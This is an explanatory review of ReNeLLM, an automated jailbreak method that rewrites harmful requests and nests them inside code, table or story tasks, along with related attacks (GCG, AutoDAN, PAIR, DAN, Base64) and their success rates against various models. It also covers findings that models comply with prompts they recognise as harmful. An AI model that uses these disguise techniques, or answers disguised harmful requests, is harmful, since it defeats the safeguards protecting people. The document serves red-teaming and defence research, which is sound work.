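# ReNeLLM, an automated jailbreak method, and what it showed about safety training

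## What ReNeLLM is and how it works

ReNeLLM is an automated method for testing whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, refuse harmful requests. It rewords a request that a model would normally refuse, keeps the meaning, and places the result inside an ordinary-looking task such as completing a piece of code. Researchers at Nanjing University and Meituan, a Chinese technology company, introduced it in November 2023 in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023). A conference version (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) appeared in June 2024 in the proceedings of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

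### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. Some of this fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, and another part, called safety training, teaches it to refuse harmful ones.

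One common technique for both is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they rated highly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that these ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Safety training of this kind also changes what the model tends to say while leaving its knowledge in place, so a model that declines to explain something may still be able to explain it.

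Safety training works fairly well on plain requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, a figure that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) cite in *Jailbroken* before showing how to get around the training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give. In Wei and colleagues' more precise definition, an attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something the model was trained to avoid, then submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or quality, so an attack can count as successful even if the answer is wrong or useless.

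Developers run such attacks on their own models (red teaming), then train the models to refuse the ones that succeed (adversarial training). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now use adversarial training on almost all state-of-the-art models, yet attackers still succeed at a high rate. ReNeLLM is a red-teaming method that produces many jailbreaks so that researchers can see where models fail to refuse.

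### The methods it set out to improve on

Ding and colleagues sort earlier jailbreaks into prompts that people wrote by hand and prompts that an algorithm found.

The best-known hand-written jailbreak prompt is DAN, for "Do Anything Now", which asks the model to play a character with no restrictions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts tended to be long, averaging 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), and often combined several tricks.

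Ding and colleagues criticize this approach because such prompts take careful design and stop working once they circulate on public websites and developers update their models. For the second point they cite only two online collections of prompts, but Shen and colleagues measured it. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the prompts they tested fell below a 10% success rate. The decline was neither quick nor complete, though, and one of the most effective prompts had stayed online for more than 240 days. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts also undid much of the update's effect, raising the success rate from 48% to 86%. OpenAI's safeguard had apparently covered particular wordings better than the requests behind them, and ReNeLLM's first stage is designed to exploit this weakness.

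*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which automates the writing of jailbreaks. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix of extra tokens. It searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun that way tends to continue. At each step, the algorithm computes gradients, which estimate how changing the token at each position in the suffix would affect that probability. It uses them to shortlist replacement tokens, tests a random sample of these, and keeps the best one. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so the search has to run on open models that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues then tried the finished suffixes on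 closed models, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

GCG's suffixes are gibberish, which makes them easy to catch. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and blocks the most improbable texts. The search is also slow, typically needing about 256,000 queries per request.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also automates the attack, but produces readable text. It starts from a hand-written jailbreak, has a language model produce variants, and improves them with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that imitates natural selection. The algorithm scores each variant, again by the probability of an agreeing reply. The highest-scoring variants pass unchanged into the next generation. The others swap sentences and words, and a language model rewords some of them at random. The search ends when the target's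 reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or when the budget runs out.

Liu and colleagues report that AutoDAN's prompts get past perplexity filters, so Ding and colleagues' criticism that algorithmic methods produce meaningless suffixes does not apply to it. But AutoDAN is still slow, and it still depends on an open model because its fitness score requires the exact probabilities that the model assigns to each token.

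PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), described by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, does not need access to the target model's weights. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge model decides whether the answer amounts to a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and verdict and tries again, using the full history of attempts. Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these conversations in parallel for three rounds each, a maximum of 90 queries per request, and often needed fewer than twenty. PAIR did poorly against the most cautious models of the time, succeeding on 4% of requests for Llama 2 and none for Claude 2. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) also objects that PAIR's prompts are unnaturally long and that storing the history uses many tokens.

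PAIR, ReNeLLM's closest relative, doesn't fit the case that Ding and colleagues make for their own method. They write that existing jailbreaks require either intricate manual design or optimization on an open model, and PAIR requires neither. When searching for a prompt that works, PAIR's attacker can invent almost any argument or story and learns from each failure, whereas ReNeLLM picks at random from a short, fixed set of moves.

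Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested the older methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 50 harmful requests and no added defence. AutoDAN succeeded on 76% of the requests, PAIR on 22% and GCG on none. AutoDAN's readable prompts clearly worked better there than GCG's strings of nonsense, but the test covered only one small model and did not include ReNeLLM.

### The objective

Ding and colleagues state the task as an optimization problem:

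$$S^* = \underset{S}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; LLM_{eval}\big(LLM_{mut}(S(X))\big)$$

- $X$ is the original harmful request.
- $S$ is a sequence of editing actions from a finite list of possibilities, and $S(X)$ is the prompt that results from applying them to the request.
- $LLM_{mut}$ is the "model under test", or target model. $LLM_{mut}(S(X))$ is its answer to the edited prompt.
- $LLM_{eval}$ is the judge model, which scores how harmful that answer is.
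- "Argmax over $S$" means the choice of $S$ that makes the score as high as possible, and $S^*$ is the name for that choice.

In words: find the way of editing the request that draws the most harmful answer from the target.

ReNeLLM has far fewer edits to choose from than GCG, which chooses among all the tokens in a model's vocabulary at every position of its suffix. ReNeLLM has six rewriting operations and three task settings, and each attempt uses between one and six of the operations, in some order. If no operation repeats within an attempt, there are 6 + 30 + 120 + 360 + 720 + 720 = 1,956 possible sequences, which the three settings raise to 5,868 combinations. The number of distinct prompts is much larger, because a language model carries out each operation and can word the result in many ways.

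The formula describes a search for the highest-scoring edit, but in practice the judge returns only a 0 or a 1, so every successful edit ties for the maximum. ReNeLLM stops at the first one it finds, without comparing it to others.

### The loop

Each round begins with the prompt rewriting stage, which starts from the original request. ReNeLLM randomly chooses how many rewriting operations to apply and in what order, and a language model carries them out one after another. The operations change the request's length, word order, spelling, language or style, or add meaningless characters.

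A judge model then checks that the request is still harmful, because several rewordings in a row can garble it until nothing harmful is left, and answering a harmless request is not a safety failure. The check is rough because the judge classifies only the reworded text as harmful or not, without comparing it to the original, so a request that had drifted from one harmful subject to another would pass.

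If the text fails the check, the round ends. If it passes, ReNeLLM moves on to scenario nesting, where it places the reworded request inside one of three settings chosen at random (completing code, filling in a table or continuing a text). The target model receives the combined prompt, and the judge scores its answer. If the answer is harmful, the search ends. Otherwise, ReNeLLM discards the rewording and starts again from the original request, for up to twenty rounds. If all twenty fail, it keeps the last prompt.

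In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 did both the rewording and the judging during the search, and Claude 2 was the target. Both were safety-trained commercial models, but GPT-3.5 followed instructions to rewrite harmful requests so that Claude 2 would answer them. Ding and colleagues then tried the finished prompts on other models, where most of them also worked.

This loop requires no training. The choices are drawn at random, and no round uses the results of an earlier one, so there are no parameters to adjust and no gradients to compute. ReNeLLM needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies, which an ordinary customer has, and it works without the target's weights or token probabilities. The search therefore takes little setup and runs directly on closed models, whereas GCG and AutoDAN have to find a prompt on an open model, and that prompt may not transfer.

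The judge decides when the search stops, so if it labels a harmless answer harmful, ReNeLLM records a jailbreak that never happened. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time and wrongly flagged 16% of the answers that were not jailbreaks. The comparison did not include GPT-3.5, which ReNeLLM uses as its judge.

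### Why the authors expected it to work

Safety-trained models easily reject plainly worded harmful requests, so Ding and colleagues concluded that the key was to disguise the intent by rewriting the requests. They say they took inspiration from Noam Chomsky's transformational-generative grammar, a theory of how sentences with different surface forms derive from common underlying structures. The connection is loose, since changing the order of words has something to do with grammar in Chomsky's sense, but misspelling them does not. Some of the operations rest on more practical assumptions, for instance that a mixture of languages is harder for a model to understand than a single one.

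Ding and colleagues offer a more developed hypothesis for nesting. Fine-tuning teaches models to carry out familiar kinds of task, so a model should be more likely to respond to a request that arrives as part of one. The hypothesis draws on earlier work by Youliang Yuan and colleagues, who had found that chatting in cipher could get past safety training, but only with ciphers that occur in the model's pretraining data, since the model has to be able to read the disguise. Ding and colleagues inferred that a good setting must appear in the training data and must matter to the model's abilities. Code seemed to meet both conditions, since some researchers credit training on code with improving models' reasoning. The team started with code completion and asked language models to suggest similar settings.

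The three settings Ding and colleagues settled on have blanks for the model to fill, like a cloze test. They also expected the surrounding task to draw some of the model's attention away from the harmful request, and later examined this by measuring which words the model weighted most.

These were reasons for trying the design, and the method's success does not confirm all of them. For example, one could test the claim that a setting must be familiar from training by comparing a familiar setting with an unfamiliar one, but Ding and colleagues report no such comparison.

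### Limits the authors admit

The three settings never change. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this may make defence easier, because a developer could filter for those settings or train a model specifically on them. They suggest that language models might generate new settings automatically. In their survey of 116 jailbreak methods, Mia and colleagues single out the same weakness, along with the evaluation's use of mainly English prompts.

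Ding and colleagues expect some difficulty adapting ReNeLLM to other languages, since not every rewriting operation makes sense in a language very different from English. So the results provide little evidence about how well safety training holds up in most of the world's languages, even though one of the six operations mixes a second language into the request.

Choosing combinations at random is simple but probably wasteful, and the authors propose using reinforcement learning to find good ones sooner. The method also relies on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are paid online services that are expensive to use at scale and that their owners can alter or withdraw. The authors left open whether smaller models could do the rewording and judging equally well.

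Ding and colleagues also concede that attackers could misuse the method, but argue that publishing it is justified because exposing weaknesses speeds up work on defences. Their ethics statement doesn't mention giving developers advance notice. By contrast, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and Wei and colleagues informed OpenAI and Anthropic and withheld the exact prompts for their strongest attacks.

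## What the experiments measured

Ding and colleagues tested ReNeLLM on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had compiled for their work on GCG. GPT-4 sorted the requests into seven categories from OpenAI's usage policy. The categories are very uneven in size, with 248 requests for illegal activity and 27 for economic harm. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, so Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use a subset of 50 requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

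The target models, all from 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Instant (labelled "Claude-1" in the results) and Claude 2, and three sizes of Meta's open model, Llama 2. The team used no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a user's message). They set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero.

ReNeLLM produced six prompts for each request. The attack success rate appears to be the share of all these prompts that worked. On the 39 requests about physical harm, GPT-3.5's rate was 69.7%, which matches 163 of the 234 prompts but no whole number of requests. The ensemble rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the six prompts worked.

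### Success rates and search times

The first five rows below give the percentage of attacks that GPT-4 judged successful. The last row uses a simpler keyword check.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant | Claude 2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| AutoDAN | 44.4 | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 33.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| ReNeLLM | 86.9 | 58.9 | 90.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
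| ReNeLLM, ensemble of six | 99.8 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| ReNeLLM, by keywords | 87.9 | 71.6 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 47.9 |

ReNeLLM beat the older methods on every model, but the comparison is less fair on the closed models. GCG and AutoDAN searched for their prompts on Llama 2, so their low scores on the closed models mostly reflect how badly those prompts transferred. GCG's prompts had transferred much better to OpenAI's models in Zou and colleagues' own tests. The Llama 2 results are more persuasive because GCG and AutoDAN had the advantage of searching on the target itself, and ReNeLLM still did better with prompts it had found on Claude 2.

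GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant complied more often than Claude 2. Claude 2's rate of 69.6% is lower than one might expect, since the search selected the prompts using that model. In most of the other cases, either the search failed or GPT-4 disagreed with GPT-3.5, the judge during the search. Most searches ended within three rounds, which suggests that disagreement between the judges explains much of the shortfall.

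Larger Llama 2 models did not refuse more of the prompts. The 13-billion-parameter version complied with 50.1% of them, about the same share as the 7-billion version, and the 70-billion version complied with 62.8%.

ReNeLLM was also faster, taking 132 seconds on average to jailbreak Llama 2, against 565 for GCG and 956 for AutoDAN. The averages cover only 16 requests, drawn from those on which several methods had succeeded, so they leave out the time each method spent on requests where it failed. PAIR has no figure because it rarely succeeded on Llama 2.

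### What each stage contributed

Ding and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes components one at a time, to find out which part of the method mattered. They tested two of the six rewriting operations (shortening the request and misspelling sensitive words) and one of the three settings, code completion. The table gives the success rates, as scored by GPT-4. It omits shortening, which helped less than misspelling on most models.

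| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Misspelling only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Code completion only | 95.4 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| Misspelling and code completion | 90.2 | 37.5 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| Full ReNeLLM | 86.9 | 58.9 | 69.6 | 51.2 |

Neither rewriting operation alone succeeded more than 1.6% of the time on any model. Nesting alone was enough for GPT-3.5 and succeeded 62.3% of the time on Claude Instant, but it hardly worked on any size of Llama 2. Combining rewriting and nesting worked much better on Llama 2 than the separate results would suggest. Misspelling alone succeeded 0.2% of the time and code completion alone 0.6%, but together they succeeded 22.7% of the time.

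GPT-3.5 is the exception, because every addition to plain code completion lowered the attack success rate. Perhaps rewording made some requests harder to understand, or GPT-3.5 was less susceptible to table filling and text continuation than to code completion. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it never tests those two settings separately.

The last step in the table is also harder to interpret than the earlier ones. Full ReNeLLM has more operations and settings than the reduced versions, but it also has up to twenty rounds to find a prompt that works, while the reduced versions appear to be single, fixed attempts. Some of the rise from 26.9% to 69.6% on Claude 2 may therefore come from retrying until a prompt worked. Testing a fixed combination with the same number of attempts would have shown how much of the rise came from retrying.

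### Six tries instead of one

The ensemble rates are close to 100%, but six tries would raise almost any success rate. Suppose that each prompt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All six fail with probability $(1-p)^6$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^6.$$

For GPT-4, $p$ is 0.589, so the ensemble rate under independence would be $1-0.411^6$, or 99.5%. The reported rate is 96.0%. This means GPT-4 never answered about 21 of the 520 requests harmfully, compared with the two or three expected under independence.

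The gap is much wider for physical harm, the category with the lowest success rate on every model. On Llama 2 7B, 34.2% of those prompts worked, so at least one of six independent tries should succeed for 91.9% of the requests, but the reported figure is 74.4%. In the other six categories, the same calculation for this model comes within three percentage points of the reported rate.

The formula overshoots because it gives every request the same chance of success. If a model always answers one request and never answers another, the average success rate is 50%. The formula then predicts 98.4% after six tries, but the true ensemble rate stays at 50%. Real requests lie between these extremes, and the more their chances of success differ, the less extra tries help. The physical-harm figures are consistent with this. Of 234 prompts, 80 worked, all for 29 of the 39 requests. Nearly half the prompts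 for those 29 requests succeeded, and all sixty prompts for the other ten failed.

Some refusals were robust, at least against the variants that ReNeLLM produced, but most were not. Ding and colleagues rightly conclude that a model's refusal of one version of a request is weak evidence of how it will respond to another.

Repeating a request can work even without disguising it. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording. It refused all of them when asked once. When they asked each one 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, which makes answers vary, it gave at least one answer that a model judge counted as harmful for half of the requests. One author checked by hand and put the figure at about 42%. They recommend giving the plain request as many tries as the attack gets, to separate the effect of rewording from that of repetition. The ReNeLLM experiments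 lack such a baseline.

### Problems with the scoring

Ding and colleagues probably misstated their keyword check. They write that an attack counts as successful if the answer contains any word from their list, which they built following Liu and colleagues. But that earlier list consists of typical refusals, so an attack should count as successful if the answer contains none of them. *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, a later paper by the team (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), defines the check this way.

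Even a correctly described keyword check can overcount successful attacks, because a model can avoid refusing and still provide nothing harmful. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case in attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. These attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by keywords, but 2.7% when a model checked how specific and convincing the answers were. In one sample of 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English. A keyword check could similarly count a nested request as a success if the model completes the table or the code with harmless filler.

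GPT-4 was the better judge, though its task was crude. It received only the answer and checked it for anything potentially harmful, unethical or illegal. It did not assess whether the answer addressed the original request or would be useful to anyone. It didn't flag everything, since it classified almost none of the responses to plain requests as harmful. The doubtful cases are answers that attempt the task and repeat the harmful subject but add only vague steps.

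Mistakes of this kind matter more for the ensemble rate, because a request counts as a success if even one of its six answers is wrongly flagged. If a judge had the 16% false-alarm rate that Chao and colleagues measured for GPT-4, and its errors were independent, it would report a jailbreak for 65% of requests that drew six harmless answers. The real inflation is probably much smaller, because plain refusals are easy to recognise, but it is still a reason to rely more on the single-prompt rates.

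GPT-4 also judged its own answers. By the keyword check, GPT-4 looks easier to jailbreak than Claude 2 (71.6% against 60.0%), while GPT-4's judgements suggest the reverse (58.9% against 69.6%). This reversal would be expected if GPT-4 judged its own answers leniently. It could also have arisen if GPT-4 responded more often with harmless filler and Claude 2 sometimes apologised before complying, which a keyword check would count as a refusal. A human check of a few hundred answers could have settled the question, but without one the experiments don't establish which model was safer.

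### Later tests

The 2023 rates are out of date because the developers have long since replaced the models. Several groups have run ReNeLLM on later models, and Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, has the most results. Ding's team tested it in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, which introduces a defence called SAGE, and in *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method. An independent group (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, after merging five existing datasets and removing overlapping requests. All the rates below are for the model without any added defence.

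| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | Material | Scored by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, SAGE | 50 AdvBench requests | Refusal keywords | 90% |
| Ding and colleagues, SAGE | 500 ReNeLLM prompts | GPT judge | 47% |
| Ding and colleagues, SDGO | 120 AdvBench requests | GPT-4o | 60% |
| Ding and colleagues, SDGO | 100 requests from another dataset | GPT-4o | 48% |
| Xin and colleagues | 417 requests from five datasets | GPT-4 | 56% |

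The keyword check may well be part of the reason for the 90% rate, but a model judge would probably have reported a high rate too. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the same answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.5, which is possible only if at least three quarters of them scored above 3. So the prompts must have differed in strength, or the judges in how strict they were. The four rates from yes-or-no model judges are reasonably close together, at around half.

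That is roughly Llama 2 7B's rate in 2023, although Xin and colleagues measured 69% for that older model on their own requests. Their rates were 90% for GPT-4 Turbo and 76% for GPT-4o. On both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM had the highest success rate of all the attacks they tried. These results come from people with no stake in the method, and they leave little doubt that it worked on models released well after it.

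In the SAGE experiments, ReNeLLM succeeded on 20% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judged by keywords, compared with 98% for GPT-4o and 96% for DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of Claude's answers at an average of 1.7 out of 5.

In the broadest recent benchmark, *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attacks on ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, 66.6%, and took 48 seconds per attack on Llama 3 8B. That average success rate combines results from fairly recent models and some that were never hard to jailbreak, so it can't be used as the rate for any one model.

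*Safety Paradox* (2026) also ran ReNeLLM on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a baseline for a new attack. It limited the search to five rounds instead of twenty, so the test was weaker than the original design.

There appear to be no published ReNeLLM results for the newest models. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other automated attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models confirm it. The most successful attack, a branching search over possible prompts, worked on 5.0% of requests to Claude Fable 5, 8.5% to Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.8% to Claude Fable 5.1.

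## Why safety training did not cover these prompts

Ding and colleagues think that a model puts safety before usefulness when it gets a plain harmful request, but reverses this priority when the request is nested inside another task. The model then does the harmless-looking outer task and answers the harmful request in the process.

### Where the model's attention goes

Ding and colleagues based this explanation on a measurement of which words most influenced the model's output. They scored each word by the size of its gradient, the same kind of estimate that GCG uses to choose tokens. In a plain request, both the instruction to write something and the verb naming the crime scored high. Rewording the request spread the scores out somewhat, but the model still refused. When the team also nested the request inside another task, the highest scores moved to words from that outer task, and the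 model complied.

This evidence is weak. The team shows only eleven prompts, made from three requests, as shaded text without averages, and doesn't name the model. Every nested prompt in the sample succeeded and every other prompt failed, so the shift might be a side effect of nesting, unrelated to compliance. Llama 2 7B refused about half of ReNeLLM's prompts, and comparing those with the ones it answered would have been a better test.

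The scores are also hard to interpret. A model that fills in a table on the requested subject must have used the harmful request, so a low score for the harmful words can't mean that the model ignored them. A high score could mean either that the words pushed the model toward refusing or that they told it what to write about.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, studied other jailbreaks on a larger scale. They used the attention weights inside the model, which determine how much it draws on each token of the prompt when it starts to reply. For each attention head, one of the many components that compute such weights, they calculated

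$$\text{attention rate}=\frac{p_a}{p_b},$$

where $p_b$ is the total weight on the harmful request when it stands alone, and $p_a$ is the weight on it once the attacker has added the jailbreak text. A rate of 0.3 means that the request receives 30% of the attention it had before.

Hu and colleagues ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests and four open models. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to 0.3 at the end. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so length can't explain the fall. They found the same pattern with AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented conversations that steer the model toward compliance. For these two attacks, they replaced random parts of finished prompts with a placeholder. The more of the jailbreak text they left intact, the more often the attack worked and the less attention the request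 received.

These results make the attention account more plausible, but Hu and colleagues didn't test ReNeLLM, and falling attention could accompany a successful jailbreak without causing it. Their defence, attention sharpening, divides the raw attention scores by a number below 1 before the model converts them into weights, so the tokens with the highest scores get a larger share of the attention. On prompts that had all succeeded without a defence, it cut the success rate to 51% on average, but this doesn't settle whether falling attention is the cause.

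Hu and colleagues give two possible reasons why sharpening partly worked as a defence. It might return attention to the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or it might concentrate attention on the jailbreak text, so that the model attends too little to the request to answer it. Since the defence could work by either raising or lowering attention to the request, its partial success doesn't show that lost attention caused the jailbreaks.

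### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues had already proposed two causes of jailbreaks, both in how developers train models. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, they told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so training to follow instructions favours obeying it. As with GCG, the model then tends to continue with the harmful answer, because a refusal would rarely follow such an opening in the pretraining data. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a simple greeting, the attack stopped working.

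The other cause, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models had apparently learned to read it in pretraining, but their safety training probably contained no examples of refusing encoded requests. Milder disguises, such as synonyms for sensitive words, translation and unusual output formats, can exploit the same weakness.

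ReNeLLM probably exploits both competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Safety training may have missed requests with misspellings, slang or mixed languages, and the outer task gives the model a harmless instruction to follow. Ding and colleagues' explanation, that models prioritize usefulness over safety, is a version of competing objectives, the only one of the two causes they mention when summarizing Wei and colleagues' work. But nesting could also succeed through mismatched generalization, if safety training included few harmful requests inside half-finished tables. The ablation can't distinguish between the causes, because either could explain why nesting and rewriting worked so much better together.

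Some evidence points to a conflict between objectives inside models. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites Deng and colleagues, who found that computations for safety and for continuing a text compete at identifiable attention heads. This could matter for ReNeLLM, since all three of its settings leave blanks for the model to fill.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not remove either cause. A larger model still has conflicting objectives, and it has more abilities that safety training would have to cover.

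### Training on one setting and testing on others

Ding and colleagues came closer to testing for mismatched generalization when they tried to fix the problem. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on data that included harmful requests nested in code completion, along with an instruction to put safety first and scrutinize the prompt. They tested it on the two settings they had left out of the fine-tuning data. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% in table filling, but was still 88.1% in text continuation.

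This test is the paper's most direct evidence on how far safety training generalizes, because the team changed the training and observed the result, while the attention scores only describe a model as it was. The test also varied the setting while keeping the general kind of harmful request the same. If the model had learned to look for a harmful request inside any task, text continuation should have improved about as much as table filling. It improved less, so the model seems to have learned something narrower.

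Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity between table filling and code completion. Both templates do ask the model, in nearly the same words, to improve a piece of formatted text by adding detail, while text continuation places the request in a story. So even the fall to 0% may mean only that the model had learned to refuse prompts with that wording. It might also have refused harmless tables, but the team didn't test this.

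The experiment also covers only one model and apparently one training run. Ding and colleagues don't report how often text continuation prompts succeeded before training. If they too succeeded every time, the improvement was about 12 percentage points. The researchers also don't say whether the safety instruction was present during the test. It probably wasn't, because that instruction had stopped every prompt on this model without any fine-tuning.

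*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more recent evidence for this, using prompts that break off partway and leave the model to continue them. Safety tuning on three categories of these prompts made the model more vulnerable to most of the other categories. The proposed explanation is that the model learned surface patterns and missed the underlying concept. A model that had learned to refuse the request itself would refuse it however someone presented it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls this property invariance.

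Safe behaviour may also be harder to transfer to new tasks than ability is. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), Slutzky, Slor and colleagues trained AI agents to imitate either a teacher that performed tasks safely or one that ignored safety. The agents copied either teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but copying the safe teacher was considerably harder on new tasks, both for a simulated drone and for a language model working with customer records.

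For a simple class of control problems, Slutzky and colleagues also proved that the best safe behaviour can change more sharply from task to task than the best behaviour without safety requirements. (The function from tasks to behaviour has a higher Lipschitz constant.) Sharper changes make it harder to infer the right behaviour for a new task from examples of others. The work suggests that adding more settings to the training data may not be enough, although the proof doesn't cover language models and none of the experiments involved nested prompts.

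### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

A model might answer a nested request because it doesn't recognize the harm, or it might recognize the harm and answer anyway. Ding and colleagues tested recognition separately by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only whether the finished prompts contained anything harmful. Blocking the prompts that GPT-3.5 flagged would have cut ReNeLLM's success rate by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 86.0 for GCG, 64.2 for PAIR and 50.8 for AutoDAN.

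Yet GPT-3.5 had labelled the same reworded requests harmful when asked the same question during the search, before ReNeLLM nested them in an outer task. The outer task therefore seems to have hidden harm that GPT-3.5 could recognize when given the reworded request alone.

GPT-4 had much less trouble recognizing the prompts as harmful. Blocking the ones it flagged would have cut ReNeLLM's success rate by 89.4 points. But when it received the prompts as ordinary requests, it gave harmful answers to 58.9% of them. If it would have flagged 89.4% of that full set, then it gave harmful answers to at least 48% of the prompts (89.4 + 58.9 − 100) even though it would have flagged them.

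A model can label a request harmful when asked to judge it, yet comply when asked to answer it. Ding and colleagues call this the discrimination-generation gap. They mentioned it only briefly in 2023, but made it the starting point of their two 2025 papers. In the SAGE paper, they asked five open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google to judge 500 ReNeLLM prompts and, separately, to answer them. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the percentage of harmful answers that were responses to prompts the model had recognized as harmful.

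| Model | Recognized (%) | Resisted (%) | Recognized but complied (%) | Harmful answers to recognized prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 53 | 26.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 35 | 57.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 | 8 | 78.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 21 | 79.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | 37 | 62.6 | 99.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that gave a large share of its harmful answers because it failed to recognize the harm. On the other four models, at least 85% of the harmful answers were to prompts that the model could identify as harmful. The larger Llama model recognized more of the prompts as harmful than the smaller one did, but it resisted fewer of them.

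Recognizing a prompt does not seem to have helped Qwen2.5 7B resist it. The model resisted 27 of the 420 prompts it recognized (6%) and 11 of the 80 it didn't (14%).

In the SDGO paper, Ding and colleagues extended the comparison to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 and found a gap in almost all seven models. Their measure of this "safety gap" also counts prompts that a model failed to recognize as harmful but answered harmlessly. Across four attacks, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 36%, of which only 21 percentage points were cases where it recognized the harm and complied.

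The recognition rates may also overstate how well the models recognized harm. All 500 prompts in the SAGE test were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. The test also used the same broad question that GPT-4 had used to score answers in 2023. Adding harmless requests in the same nested settings would have shown how much of the score came from telling harmful requests apart from harmless ones.

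These models can recognize the harm in a request when asked to look for it, but that doesn't show that they recognize it while answering. Asking a model to look for harm may prompt an analysis that it doesn't do when asked to complete a table.

### What happens inside the model

In the SAGE paper, Ding and colleagues looked for this difference in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each token. They took 100 harmless requests, 100 plain harmful ones and 100 jailbreak prompts from four methods, including ReNeLLM, and plotted the hidden state at each prompt's last token in two dimensions. On all three models they tested, a line separated the harmless requests from the plain harmful ones. The jailbreak prompts moved toward the harmless side, and adding an instruction to check for harm moved them back.

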